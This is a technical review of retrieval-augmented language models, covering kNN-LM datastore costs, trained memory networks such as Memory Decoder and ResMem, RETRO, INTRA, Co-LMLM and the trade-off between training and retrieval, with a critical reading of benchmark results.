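In a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a key typically has 4,096 numbers. At 16-bit precision each number takes 2 bytes, and the token's ID takes another 4, so every token of the corpus needs 8,196 bytes. A compressed search index needs only about 72 bytes per token. In the version that Han and colleagues describe, 64 of these hold a rough copy of the key and 8 identify the entry. At these rates, datastores come to the following sizes:

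| Corpus | Tokens | Full keys | Compressed index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths textbooks | 200 million | 1.6 TB | 14 GB |
| Wikipedia, news and reviews | 610 million | 5.0 TB | 44 GB |
| English Wikipedia | 4.8 billion | 39 TB | 350 GB |
| The Pile, a large mixed collection | 207 billion | 1,700 TB | 15 TB |

Geng and colleagues report sizes of 15 GB and 44 GB for the first two datastores. The full keys for the larger one would take up more than 2,000 times as much space as its 2.2 GB of text, so these figures seem to leave them out. Even without them, the larger index takes up 20 times as much space as the text. Searching for passages needs far less space. Han and colleagues' BM25 index for all of English Wikipedia takes up 16.7 GB.

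The keys also work with only one model, because another model would represent the same text with different vectors. Geng and colleagues had to build separate datastores for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. A developer who replaces or retrains the base model has to run the new model over the entire corpus to rebuild the index. A BM25 index contains only words, so it works with any model.

### Search time

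The measured slowdowns vary a lot. In a test by Cao and colleagues on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a kNN-LM took 2.17 times as long as the base model, and putting retrieved passages in the prompt took 1.51 times as long. *MLP Memory* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used a datastore of 5 billion tokens. Its figures imply that the kNN-LM took about seven times as long as the base model to write text, even with the keys cut from 4,096 numbers to 256. The size of the datastore probably explains much of the difference, since searching more entries takes longer.

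When He et al. made their kNN-LM skip half of its searches, it ran almost twice as fast, so searching must have taken up nearly all of its running time.

### Private text in the datastore

If a datastore contains private text, such as emails or medical notes, the system can reveal it. Suppose a stored email contains someone's telephone number, and a user types the words that come just before it. The new hidden state nearly matches the stored key, so the neighbours give the correct first digit a probability close to 1. The base model has no information about the number, so it gives each digit about 0.1. With λ at only 0.1, the correct digit gets a mixed probability of 0.19 and every other digit gets 0.09. The next search can find the second digit in the same way.

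A low λ keeps the neighbours from overriding the base model's confident predictions, but it gives little protection here because the model is usually uncertain about exactly the details that make a record private. To get the number, the user still has to know or guess the wording before it, and the search has to find the right entry.

Geng and colleagues nevertheless say one advantage of models with retrieval is that they raise fewer privacy concerns. If private text stays out of the parameters, an owner can delete a record or give each user a separate datastore. But neither measure protects a record from someone who is allowed to search the datastore that holds it.

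### Fewer entries and fewer searches

Junxian He and colleagues tried three ways to make the search more efficient on WikiText-103: skipping searches, removing entries and shortening the keys. To remove entries, they merged each entry with any of its nearest neighbours that stored the same token. This made the datastore 40% smaller and raised perplexity by 0.2. The same reduction would usefully shrink the 44 GB index to about 26 GB, but that is still far larger than the text.

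Shortening the keys worked better. Junxian He and colleagues did this with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the vectors differ most. The kNN-LM ran 3.6 times as fast, and its perplexity fell slightly. In another test, where the datastore improved the predictions much more, shorter keys made it 3.3 times as fast and lowered perplexity by a full point. But in that test the system could skip only 10% of its searches before perplexity rose by 0.1, so skipping searches saved less time where the datastore helped more.

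A system can also reuse earlier search results. *Efficient Machine Translation Domain Adaptation* (2022) describes a translation system that keeps the neighbours' predictions from earlier steps of the current translations, so it doesn't have to search the datastore at every step.

RetoMaton, a 2022 system whose code Geng and colleagues built on, follows sequences in the stored text. Each entry has a pointer to the entry for the next token in the corpus. If a search after "Dickens is the author of" finds "Oliver" and the system writes that word, the pointer leads to "Twist". The system can use the entries its pointers lead to as its next neighbours instead of searching, and go back to a full search when too few pointers are left. This works well as long as the new text keeps following text in the datastore.

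### Copying whole spans

*Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes NEST, a system that avoids storing the keys. An ordinary search first picks 40 passages of fewer than 200 tokens from a collection of about 33 million. The language model then processes these passages to compute their keys as needed, so the search for tokens covers at most 8,000 entries. The first search also removes similarly worded entries from passages on other subjects, but it has the usual trouble finding the York article for the Copsi question.

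NEST sets the weights anew at each step. If d₁ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and dₖ the distance to the farthest one retrieved, the base model's share of the prediction is

σ((d₁/dₖ − a) / b)

Here a and b are constants, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the speed test, a was 0.3 and b was 0.1. When the nearest neighbour is at a tenth of the farthest distance, the base model's share is 0.12, so the neighbours largely decide the next token. At six tenths, the base model's share is 0.95.

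When the neighbours have at least half of the weight, NEST proposes the chosen token together with the words that follow it in the corpus. The language model then checks the whole span in a single run, whereas writing it token by token would take one run per token. The chance of keeping each further token w is

min(1, p(w) / (γ · pₘₐₓ))

where p(w) is the token's mixed probability, pₘₐₓ is that of the most likely token at that point, and γ sets how lenient the check is. Li and colleagues chose a γ of 0.05, which is very lenient. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.6, NEST always keeps a copied token with at least 0.03, and keeps one with 0.015 half of the time. At the first rejection, it drops the rest of the span and chooses a new token from the mixture. If it keeps the whole span, it goes on copying from the same passage until the check rejects a token.

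With Llama-2-Chat 70B, NEST wrote short biographies 1.8 times as fast as the base model alone. Li and colleagues hadn't optimised their version of the base model for speed, so the advantage might be smaller against an optimised one.

The answers improved less than the speed. On four question sets, the 70B model's text contained a correct answer 44.1% of the time without retrieval, 44.9% as a kNN-LM and 45.2% with NEST. Putting three passages in the prompt instead gave 49.9%. The gap between NEST and retrieval in the prompt was largest on HotpotQA, at 41.4% against 52.5%. Like a plain kNN-LM, NEST has no step that joins facts from two passages.

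Because NEST copies text from its corpus, it can name the source passage for each copied token. These made up between 33% and 96% of the tokens it wrote, depending on the task and the model. With the 70B model, the copied spans averaged only 4 tokens on factual questions and 7 in biographies. A four-token span often covers just a name or a date, and identifying its source doesn't show that the passage supports the rest of the sentence.

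### Training a network to imitate the search

A trained memory replaces the search with a second network. To train this network, a developer builds a datastore and searches it for every token of the corpus, ignoring the token's own entry. The developer saves the next-token probabilities computed from the neighbours, and the network learns to reproduce them from the context alone. The developer can then discard the datastore. In use, the system mixes the network's predictions with the base model's, as a kNN-LM does with the probabilities from the neighbours.

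MLP Memory and Cao and colleagues' Memory Decoder, both from 2025, use the same loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For a context followed by the token w, it is

L = β · Σᵧ pₖₙₙ(y) · log(pₖₙₙ(y) / pₘₑₘ(y)) − (1 − β) · log pₘₑₘ(w)

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and pₘₑₘ is the memory's prediction. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when this prediction matches the neighbours' exactly. The second is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The weight β was 0.4 for MLP Memory and 0.5 for Memory Decoder.

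This has the same effect as training on a mixed target that gives a weight of β to the neighbours' probabilities and the rest to the actual next token. In the earlier Dickens example, the neighbours gave "Oliver" 0.755 and "Bleak" 0.245. If the corpus continues with "many" and β is 0.5, the memory should learn to give "many" 0.50, "Oliver" 0.38 and "Bleak" 0.12. An ordinary model would learn only from "many" at that point, while the memory also learns which words followed similar contexts elsewhere.

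This loss penalises the memory heavily when it gives a low probability to a token that the neighbours favour. Cao and colleagues have this backwards when they explain the loss's success by saying that it heavily penalises probability on tokens that the neighbours lack. For those tokens pₖₙₙ(y) is zero, so they drop out of the sum.

The two memories take different inputs. MLP Memory has eight feed-forward layers with about 1 billion parameters, and its input is a hidden state from the base model. It needs no attention because the hidden state already reflects the earlier text, but it works only with that base model. Memory Decoder is a small transformer that takes the text itself as input, so it works with any model that has the same vocabulary. A single memory with 0.5 billion parameters lowered the perplexity of Qwen models of every size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. On financial news,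 the perplexity of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 6.80 to 3.23. News reports on the same events repeat a lot of wording, which may explain part of the drop.

Wei and colleagues compare a 40 TB datastore of 5 billion tokens with the 4 GB memory that replaces it, a 10,000-fold difference. But the 40 TB figure is for uncompressed keys. A practical datastore would use a compressed index of about 360 GB, which is about 90 times the size of the memory. The memory also keeps only as much of the text as its parameters can hold.

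### Can the copy be better than the original?

Memory Decoder lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 more than the kNN-LM did. Cao and colleagues also tested an ordinary small model that they had trained further on the same text and mixed in without any imitation of neighbours. It had 124 million parameters, as many as the memory:

| Added to the base model | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.89 | 14.39 |
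| Datastore (kNN-LM) | 15.62 | 11.30 |
| Small model with ordinary training | 15.95 | 12.30 |
| Memory Decoder | 13.36 | 10.93 |

The ordinary small model produced more than three quarters of the gain for GPT-2 small and about 60% for GPT-2 XL, and imitating the neighbours accounts for the rest. The comparison with the kNN-LM is less fair, because Cao and colleagues fixed the datastore's weight at 0.25 but tuned the memory's weight, which ended up between 0.55 and 0.80. The memory can also safely take a higher weight because it gives every token some probability, while the neighbours give most tokens none.

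Wei and colleagues report that MLP Memory raised Mistral 7B's average score on five sets of questions from 32.1 to 36.1, compared with 32.6 for a kNN-LM and 33.4 for passages in the prompt. On HotpotQA, however, passages in the prompt scored 29.8 and MLP Memory scored 24.1. It is also unclear which measure was used. Wei and colleagues say they counted exact matches on most of these sets, but their scores for the base model on Natural Questions and HotpotQA are identical to those of Geng and colleagues, who measured word overlap. When Han and colleagues trained their own MLP Memory for Mistral, Mistral's average word overlap on a slightly different group of five sets rose only from 32.8 to 33.7.

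A trained memory is faster than a search, and its speed doesn't depend on the size of the corpus. Han and colleagues timed Mistral 7B on batches of 16 prompts. Adding an eight-layer memory increased the total time by about 9%. Memory Decoder increased it by 64%, although it had fewer than a third as many parameters, because its 28 layers with attention must run for every token. Cao and colleagues had measured an increase of only 28% for Memory Decoder with other models.

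### A memory as large as the model

In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained much larger memories, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, on the 207 billion tokens of the Pile. They searched for the neighbours of every token in the collection, which required compressing the keys and splitting the index into parts for many processors to search at once. They kept the probabilities of 65 tokens per position on average. At 6 bytes per token, plus a little bookkeeping, the saved predictions take up about 83 TB. A trained memory thus moves much of the work of searching from use to training.

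The main result is that adding the 6.9-billion-parameter memory to Pythia-410M, a model released in 2023 and trained on the Pile, raised its average score on 17 benchmarks from 29.86 to 37.34. Pythia-12B, from the same family, scores 37.24 with more parameters than the other two networks combined. Wei and colleagues conclude that a larger memory can be a better use of parameters than a larger base model.

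But the memory is itself a language model, which started as a copy of Pythia-6.9B. Pythia-6.9B scores 36.30 without any memory, so replacing the small model with it would bring 6.4 of the 7.5 points. The memory also trained on another 300 billion tokens after the 300 billion of Pythia's original training. Its total training took about 15% more computation than Pythia-12B's, measured roughly as parameters times training tokens and without counting the searches. The remaining 1.1 points could come from the extra training, from imitating the neighbours or from mixing two models. Wei and colleagues didn't test a Pythia-6.9B with the same amount of extra ordinary training, which would have helped to separate these causes.

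Wei and colleagues give the scores for each benchmark when the base model and the memory have the same size. Grouped by what the tasks require, the averages are:

| Tasks | Pythia-6.9B | With 6.9B memory | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts (3 benchmarks) | 13.6 | 15.7 | 16.0 |
| Multi-hop questions (3) | 11.2 | 12.8 | 11.4 |
| Language, common sense and school science (6) | 66.7 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
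| Exams and logic (3) | 24.5 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
| Detecting or avoiding falsehoods (2) | 34.5 | 36.2 | 34.1 |

The memory helped in every group, with the largest relative gains on facts and multi-hop questions. The kNN-LMs of Geng and colleagues, by contrast, lost a little on reasoning. But these results are weak evidence about reasoning. The exam and logic questions have four options, and all three systems scored about as well as guessing. Bamboogle, one of the multi-hop benchmarks, is so small that its rise from 4.0% to 5.6% represents two more correct answers.

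Wei and colleagues chose the memory's weight for each task on separate questions. For HotpotQA, the best weight was 1, so the system did not use the base model's predictions at all. The rise from 8.97% to 11.78% is therefore the difference between Pythia-6.9B and a version of it with more training. For LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the best weight was 0, so the memory contributed nothing.

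Wei and colleagues ran a better-controlled test with memories for biology and law. They compared each memory with a network of the same size, trained in the ordinary way on the same text with the same amount of computation, and mixed both into Qwen3 models in the same way. On the law benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 32.7 alone, 38.0 with the ordinary network and 41.9 with the memory. On the biology benchmark, the scores were 4.8, 11.3 and 20.0. So imitating neighbours adds something beyond training on more text. The biology memory may have gained partly by learning how the answers should look, because it was trained on the same collection of instructions that the benchmark comes from.

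### Training on the combined prediction

MLP Memory and Memory Decoder are both trained to match the neighbours' probabilities without using the base model's prediction. A memory can therefore imitate the neighbours well and still override a correct prediction from the base model. Han and colleagues found that the neighbours' probabilities make this more likely. In their Wikipedia data, a single token had at least 95% of the neighbours' probability at 87% of positions, while the base model gave one token that much probability at only 22%. A memory that imitates the neighbours learns to put nearly all its probability on one token even when several would fit.

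Their own system, ResMem, changes both the teacher and the loss. The teacher is the base model itself, reading passages that a BM25 search found for the text in question. The student is the same base model without the passages, plus a memory that can correct it. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a score for each token. ResMem's memory outputs an adjustment s to these scores z, and the combined prediction is

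p = softmax(z + γ · s)

Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and γ sets the strength of the correction. During training γ is 1, and the loss compares this combined prediction with the teacher's and with the actual next token. Where the base model's prediction already matches both, the memory has nothing to learn, so it mainly learns the changes that the passages would have made to that prediction.

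This teacher doesn't need a vector for every token. To train ResMem on 1/64 of English Wikipedia, Han and colleagues had to store 32 GiB of data, compared with 602 GiB for a memory that imitates neighbours.

They tested the memories on 38,627 questions from five datasets, with Mistral 7B as the base model. ResMem raised the average word overlap with the correct answers from 32.83 to 34.48. Han and colleagues also counted how many answers each memory corrected and how many it broke:

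| Memory | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory Decoder | 124 | 138 | −14 |
| MLP Memory | 633 | 482 | 151 |
| ResMem | 704 | 381 | 323 |

ResMem turned 21% fewer correct answers into wrong ones than MLP Memory did. Its net gain in correct answers was more than twice as large, but still less than one question in a hundred.

The new loss seems to account for little of this. When Han and colleagues trained both kinds of memory with the same passage-reading teacher, the average overlap was 33.24 with ResMem's loss and 33.12 with the older one, a difference too small to be reliable. With ResMem's loss, the memory preserved more correct answers (96.1% against 94.1%) but corrected fewer wrong ones (1.5% against 2.3%). Training on the combined prediction seems to make a memory less likely to change the model's answers, while the additional corrections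 come with the better teacher.

Perplexity was again a poor predictor of question-answering accuracy. On held-out Wikipedia text, MLP Memory lowered perplexity from 9.96 to 7.44 and ResMem lowered it only to 8.66, yet ResMem answered more questions correctly.

On HotpotQA, ResMem scored 26.29 on word overlap, almost the same as the base model with passages in its prompt (26.27). On the other datasets except PopQA, the base model did worse with passages than without them. The limits on answer length may have contributed to this, because Han and colleagues allowed up to 64 tokens with passages but only 12 for every other method, and extra words lower the score.

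ResMem's teacher reads whole passages with attention, so it could connect Copsi's town with York's rivers if the search found both articles. The memory can then learn the result without learning the steps. When a question combines facts in a new way, the memory has only the base model's hidden state to work from, and it affects only the final scores. Han and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest memories that read from and write to several layers.

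### Sources, deletion and updates

Without a datastore, a system can no longer trace a prediction to its sources, because a trained memory returns only probabilities.

Replacing the datastore with a trained memory also makes deletion harder. Cao and colleagues trained one memory on clinical notes about more than 46,000 patients and another on decisions on refugee claims in Canada. The owner of a datastore can remove a patient by deleting that patient's entries. A trained memory doesn't keep each patient's information in a separate part of its parameters, so the only sure way to remove a patient is to retrain the memory without that patient's notes.

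The memory can also reproduce its training text. In the scaling study, Wei and colleagues gave their biology memory the beginnings of 1,024 training examples and checked whether it continued them word for word. It reproduced the next 16 tokens in 49.7% of cases, compared with 42.4% for a model with ordinary training on the same data. In another test, with a hidden four-word phrase, the memory was right in 56.5% of cases and the ordinary model in 22.6%. Wei and colleagues present this as better traceability to the training data. However, reproducing private records would be a leak, and the memory doesn't identify the document the words came from.

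A trained memory also needs more training to take in new information, while a datastore only needs new entries. Developers have to train a memory for financial news on each new batch of articles, and it may lose some of what it learned before. They can keep separate memories for separate subjects, though, and replace one without changing the base model or the others.

A developer could keep the original text searchable beside the memory and look for a passage that supports each answer. For all of English Wikipedia, a BM25 index would need only 16.7 GB. But a passage found afterwards may not be the one the memory learned its answer from.

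## Does fusing retrieved text inside the network work better?

kNN-LMs and trained memories change a prediction only after the base model has finished its own computation. If retrieved text enters at the middle layers, the later layers can still work with it. One layer could pick up "York" from a passage, and a later one could use it to find York's rivers in another. RETRO, the best-known design of this kind, dates from 2021. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 also retrieve with a model's internal vectors, though some of them put the results back into the input.

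### How RETRO reads its neighbours

Borgeaud and colleagues split a text into chunks of 64 tokens. Each time the model completes a chunk, the system goes through three steps:

1. A frozen language model, BERT, turns the chunk into a vector, and a search finds the stored chunks with the closest vectors. Each of these neighbours comes with the text that followed it in its source.
2. An encoder turns each neighbour into one vector per token. The encoder also attends to the main model's hidden states for the chunk, so a passage gets different vectors depending on the text it will help to continue.
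3. While the model predicts the next chunk, some of its layers attend to these vectors, covering all the neighbours at once. This is cross-attention, which means attention to vectors from outside the model's own text.

The neighbours arrive one chunk late because the system can't search with words that the model hasn't written yet. For a token in chunk u + 1, the prediction is

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, R(C₁), …, R(Cᵤ))

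where R(C) stands for the neighbours of chunk C. Cross-attention reaches only the neighbours of the last complete chunk, Cᵤ. Earlier ones still have an effect through the hidden states they have already changed. The first chunk has no neighbours at all, so a question shorter than 64 tokens needs padding to fill a chunk before the model can answer it with retrieved text.

RETRO has cross-attention in several layers, so unlike a kNN-LM, it could in principle combine information from the articles on Copsi and York if the search found both.

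Borgeaud and colleagues found that RETRO, with a datastore of 2 trillion tokens, predicted text from the Pile about as well as GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, two of the largest models of the time, with 25 times fewer parameters. A model can do well on such a test by copying if the datastore contains wording from the test text.

### How much of the gain is copying?

*On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) reimplements RETRO to find out where its gain comes from. Most of it came from tokens that the test text shared with the datastore, and even limited overlap could lower the loss considerably. Borgeaud and colleagues had argued that RETRO both copied from the retrieved text and used it in more general ways. The later result leaves less of the gain to be explained by those more general uses.

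This resembles what Geng and colleagues found for kNN-LMs, whose gain on Wikipedia text nearly disappeared without overlapping documents. RETRO's layers may still be able to combine passages. But RETRO is trained to predict ordinary text, and copying is the easiest way to do that well when a retrieved neighbour contains the next sentence.

GPT-3 was also awkward to compare with because its developers had trained it on different data. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) reports a fairer comparison between RETRO and ordinary GPT models, all trained on the same 330 billion tokens with the same schedule. RETRO did much better on tasks that depend on factual knowledge and about equally well on the others. The paper also introduces RETRO++, a variant that puts the most relevant passage in the main model's prompt and leaves the rest to the encoder. RETRO++ scored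 8.6 points higher than the original RETRO in exact-match accuracy on Natural Questions, so having the best passage in the prompt helped even a model built to read retrieved text through its middle layers.

*InstructRetro* (2023) extended the design to a model that follows instructions. The researchers added RETRO's encoder and cross-attention to a GPT model with 43 billion parameters, then trained the resulting 48-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens with retrieval. RETRO takes neighbours as input along with its text, but instruction datasets don't include any, and searching the pretraining corpus for them returned noisy matches. The researchers therefore did the instruction training without retrieval through the encoder.

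The finished model did better than a 43-billion-parameter GPT with the same instruction training and passages in its prompt. However, it did about as well with its encoder removed. Training with retrieval had apparently made the main network better at using passages in a prompt, and it no longer needed the cross-attention that RETRO had added.

### Searching with the model's own attention

Hoffer, Blau and colleagues (2026) observe in *Retrieval from Within* that cross-attention already does a kind of search. At each layer, it compares a query vector for the current token with the vectors of the available text and gives the most weight to the closest matches. Their system, INTRA, uses the same comparison to choose passages from a whole collection.

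INTRA is built on T5Gemma 2, a model with a separate encoder and decoder. The encoder processes every passage once, in advance, and the system stores the resulting vectors. When a question arrives, BM25 picks ten passages to start from. The decoder reads the question, followed by 64 trained retrieval tokens, while attending to those ten. INTRA then takes the query vectors that the decoder's layers computed at the retrieval tokens, combines them across layers with learned weights, and scores every passage i in the collection:

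sᵢ = Σₐ max_b (qₐ · kᵢ_b) / √d

Here qₐ is one of the combined query vectors, kᵢ_b is one of the passage's vectors, and d is their length. The score is the sum of each query vector's best match in the passage. The decoder generates the answer from the four highest-scoring passages and the passage BM25 ranks first.

Hoffer and colleagues freeze the model in this last stage of training and change only about 164,000 numbers. But they had first trained the decoder to answer questions from stored vectors, and those questions included the training questions of the benchmarks they used.

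They compared INTRA with eight other ways of choosing passages, all feeding the same decoder. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the top five passages included all the needed evidence, and the percentage answered correctly. "Best other" is the highest score that any of the eight reached:

| Questions | All evidence found, best other | All evidence found, INTRA | Correct, best other | Correct, INTRA |
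|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 54.8 | 70.1 | 43.4 | 48.8 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 35.4 | 50.2 | 46.8 | 52.3 |
| MuSiQue | 10.1 | 16.9 | 13.3 | 13.9 |
| Natural Questions | 31.9 | 30.7 | 55.1 | 53.7 |

INTRA found complete evidence far more often than the other retrievers on the three multi-hop benchmarks. The others included a strong dense retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, with a second model to rerank its results, but none searched more than once. INTRA was also trained on labelled evidence for all four benchmarks, while Hoffer and colleagues used the other retrievers as released. About two thirds of the 759,000 passages in the collection were evidence for some question in the benchmarks, but INTRA kept its lead in finding evidence for multi-hop questions in a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

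The ten starting passages were essential. Without them, INTRA found complete evidence for only 40.7% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 54.8% for the best ordinary retriever. This suggests that the advantage comes more from reading something before the main search than from the model's vectors themselves. For example, once BM25 has found the article on Copsi, the decoder's query vectors can already reflect York. INTRA is then doing in two steps what a search agent does, but without writing queries.

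The answers improved much less than the retrieved evidence did. On MuSiQue, the gain of 0.6 points in correct answers is within the margin of error. The same decoder read the passages in the same way for every retriever, so the experiment doesn't test whether cross-attention is a better way to read passages than putting them in the prompt.

Another experiment suggests that the decoder got many answers right while doing little to combine facts. Hoffer and colleagues gave it 20 passages for each HotpotQA question, removed the passages one at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. For 5,288 questions, they could clearly separate the passage containing the answer from the bridge passage that leads to it. Removing the answer passage lowered the log-probability of the right answer by an average of 6.05, equivalent to cutting its probability to about one four-hundredth.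 Removing the bridge passage lowered the log-probability by only 0.16, equivalent to cutting the probability by about 15%.

On the Copsi question, the decoder would do almost as well without the article on Copsi, as long as it had the one on York. A question that asks for two rivers has few possible answers among 20 passages, so the decoder may pick the pair it finds. It may also have learned the bridge fact in training. INTRA also favours answer passages. It found the answer passage among its top ten more often than another retriever that matches many vectors per passage (73.9% against 61.9%), but found the bridge less often (84.0% against 91.1%).

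Storing the encoder's output saves time at the start of an answer. With 20 passages, INTRA produced its first token in 34 milliseconds, while a system that had to process the passages again took 103. But INTRA then generated tokens slightly more slowly, and a complete 128-token answer took about 6% longer. Like the kNN-LM, INTRA also needs a lot of storage. The vectors for a collection of only 100 million tokens take up 512 GB at 16-bit precision.

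### Fetching facts in mid-sentence

*CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that looks up facts as it writes. When a fact should come next, the model produces a special marker. The hidden state at that marker becomes the query, and a search returns the closest entry from a database of short phrases. A program inserts the phrase into the text with a closing marker, and the model continues. Like a kNN-LM, the model uses a hidden state to search for a possible continuation. But it searches only when a fact is due, and every layer can use the retrieved phrase when predicting the words that follow.

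Feldman and colleagues trained the model from scratch to depend on these lookups. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the factual phrases in 60,000 documents and wrote a question for each phrase. Two small models learned to do the same and annotated the whole training corpus. During pretraining, the loss left out the tokens inside marked phrases, so the model was not trained to memorise them. A second loss pulled the hidden state at each marker towards the vector for the matching question and away from those for other questions. The trained model then ran over the corpus once to build the database. The Wikipedia version holds about 240 million phrases.

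The largest model has 360 million parameters. Feldman and colleagues compared it with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text, and gave both models four Wikipedia passages found by BM25 in some of the tests. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary model with passages | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
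| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM with passages | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

Co-LMLM beat passages in the prompt on PopQA, which covers little-known subjects, and on SimpleQA. It lost on TriviaQA and, by a wide margin, on T-REx, where the model completes factual statements. BM25 is a fairly weak baseline, so a better retriever might have reversed the first two results. Combining the two methods worked best on every set. Feldman and colleagues point out that the SimpleQA score is higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but Claude answered without a database.

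All four sets ask for single facts, so the study doesn't test multi-hop questions. The design should suit some of them, because the model could look up "York" and then use a hidden state that includes the name to look up the rivers. Like a kNN-LM, it would have to write out the intermediate step before the second lookup.

There is little sign so far that moving facts out of the parameters leaves more room for reasoning. On five tests of common sense and school science, Co-LMLM averaged 55.1 and the ordinary model averaged 55.0.

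Feldman and colleagues checked 100 of the model's answers on PopQA and found 45 errors. In 32 cases the search returned the wrong phrase, and in 12 the model never looked up the fact it needed. When asked for the screenwriter of the film *Mary's Ankle*, for example, it looked up the year, genre and director instead. Only one error came from misusing a correct phrase. A retrieved phrase is usually just a name or a date that the model has to repeat, so there is little to misread.

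The study also compares searching by hidden state with searching in words. Co-LMLM scored 36.9 on TriviaQA. A variant that wrote out a question before each lookup scored 15.4 and took 13 times as long to form each query. But the variant relied on a separate, ready-made model to match its questions with the database, whereas Co-LMLM learned to search during training, so the gap reflects joint training as well as the form of the query.

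Unlike a trained memory, Co-LMLM stores its facts in entries that an owner can delete. In a test with invented authors, the entries for some of them were deleted. On questions about those authors, the model was then statistically indistinguishable from one that had never learned about them.

### Compressing documents into vectors

A third group of systems compresses the retrieved text. *CLaRa* (2025) compresses each document into a few vectors, which the system uses both to select the document and to answer from it. Training adjusts selection and answering together, so a wrong answer can change which documents the system ranks first. In tests that included HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, CLaRa often did better than fine-tuned systems that read the full text.

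Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2026) compress further in *One Token per Multimodal Evidence*. Their system, Latent Memory, turns each sentence or image used as evidence into a single vector. A small model with 1 billion parameters learns to produce vectors that meet three requirements: another model should be able to reconstruct the sentence from its vector, the vector should be close to those of questions it helps answer, and the answering model should respond to it as it would to the original sentence. The answering model stays frozen and receives the vectors at its input in place of the passages' words, so the vectors are a compressed prompt.

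Zheng and colleagues tested Latent Memory with Llama 3 8B and compared it with an ordinary prompt containing sentences found by a dense retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. Each method selected five pieces of evidence. "Found" is the percentage of the needed evidence among the five, and the answer score measures word overlap:

| Questions | Found, text | Found, vectors | Answers, text | Answers, vectors |
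|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 70.1 | 87.1 | 54.5 | 48.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 64.3 | 74.2 | 38.6 | 36.7 |
| MuSiQue | 34.8 | 30.1 | 24.7 | 19.2 |

On the first two sets, Latent Memory found more of the evidence but gave worse answers. By exact match, it did better on 2WikiMultihopQA (24.3 against 19.1) but worse on the other two. Representing a sentence with a single vector evidently loses some of its information. With eight vectors per sentence, the average word overlap on 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue rose from 28.0 to 32.5, slightly above the 31.7 for text. The system chose only from the few dozen sentences supplied with each question, which is much easier than searching all of Wikipedia.

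The text baseline was weaker than it could have been because its retriever had not trained on HotpotQA, while Latent Memory had. In a second comparison, with Mistral 7B, Zheng and colleagues trained the retriever on HotpotQA too. It then found 80.5% of the evidence on that dataset, compared with 86.6% for Latent Memory. Answers from the retrieved text still scored higher, at 42.5 compared with 37.8 for Latent Memory.

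Zheng and colleagues also ran CLaRa in this second setting, where it scored 15.3 on HotpotQA, compared with 37.8 for plain text found by BM25. This is weak evidence against CLaRa because they used the released model without adapting it, and their evidence consisted of single sentences, whereas CLaRa compresses whole documents.

Latent Memory clearly shortens the prompt. On HotpotQA, the question and evidence took 72 tokens as vectors and 224 as text. The method doesn't save storage for text, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. At 16-bit precision, a vector from their small model takes up about 4 kilobytes, while a typical sentence in these tests takes up perhaps 150 bytes. The method suits images better, because a picture can fill hundreds of tokens in a prompt and need far more storage than one vector.

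### Which text to train on and which to retrieve

Co-LMLM requires deciding before training which information the parameters should hold and which the database should supply. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* treats this as a question of how to divide a data budget between training and retrieval. The researchers trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, then gave them datastores of up to 20 billion tokens from the same source. The models read retrieved passages in their prompts, so the study doesn't test fusion.

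They fitted this formula to the loss on correct answers:

L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C · N^(−δ) · (D/N)^(−ζ) · log(1 + η · R)

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the datastore, each in suitable units. P(N, D) is the loss without retrieval, and the rest of the formula is the gain from retrieval. Smaller models gain more if δ is positive, and models with less training for their size gain more if ζ is positive. Both were positive on seven of the nine benchmarks.

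The pattern reversed when the researchers fitted the formula to the share of wrong answers. On all six multiple-choice benchmarks in that analysis, larger and better-trained models gained more. A passage on the right topic can make both the correct answer and the wrong options more probable, which lowers the loss without changing the model's choice. Larger models apparently used passages better to tell the options apart. The loss on the correct answer is therefore a poor guide to how to divide the data if the aim is accuracy.

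By that measure, though, small datastores gave most of the benefit. The median benefit from one datastore token per parameter was 91% of the largest benefit observed. For the 1-billion-parameter model, that means 1 billion tokens, or 1% of its largest training set. So little web text seems unlikely to contain the answers to most of the questions. Some of the gain may come from seeing text on the right topic, and testing with random passages would help show how much. Five passages of 900 tokens also exceed the models' limit of 4,096 tokens, so some of the retrieved text probably didn't fit.

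The researchers calculated how many training tokens each datastore token could replace. Above roughly five training tokens per parameter, the number was typically more than one. This ratio can make retrieval look more useful than it is, because it also rises when further training does little good. At one point on CommonsenseQA, a datastore token replaced over a thousand training tokens, but more training was barely improving the models at that point.

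A developer may not need to divide the data between training and retrieval. For models with 728 million parameters or more, a datastore of text that the model had already trained on gave 72–92% of the benefit of new text. Training on all the data and also making it searchable would keep most of the gain from retrieval, but would require storing and searching the collection.

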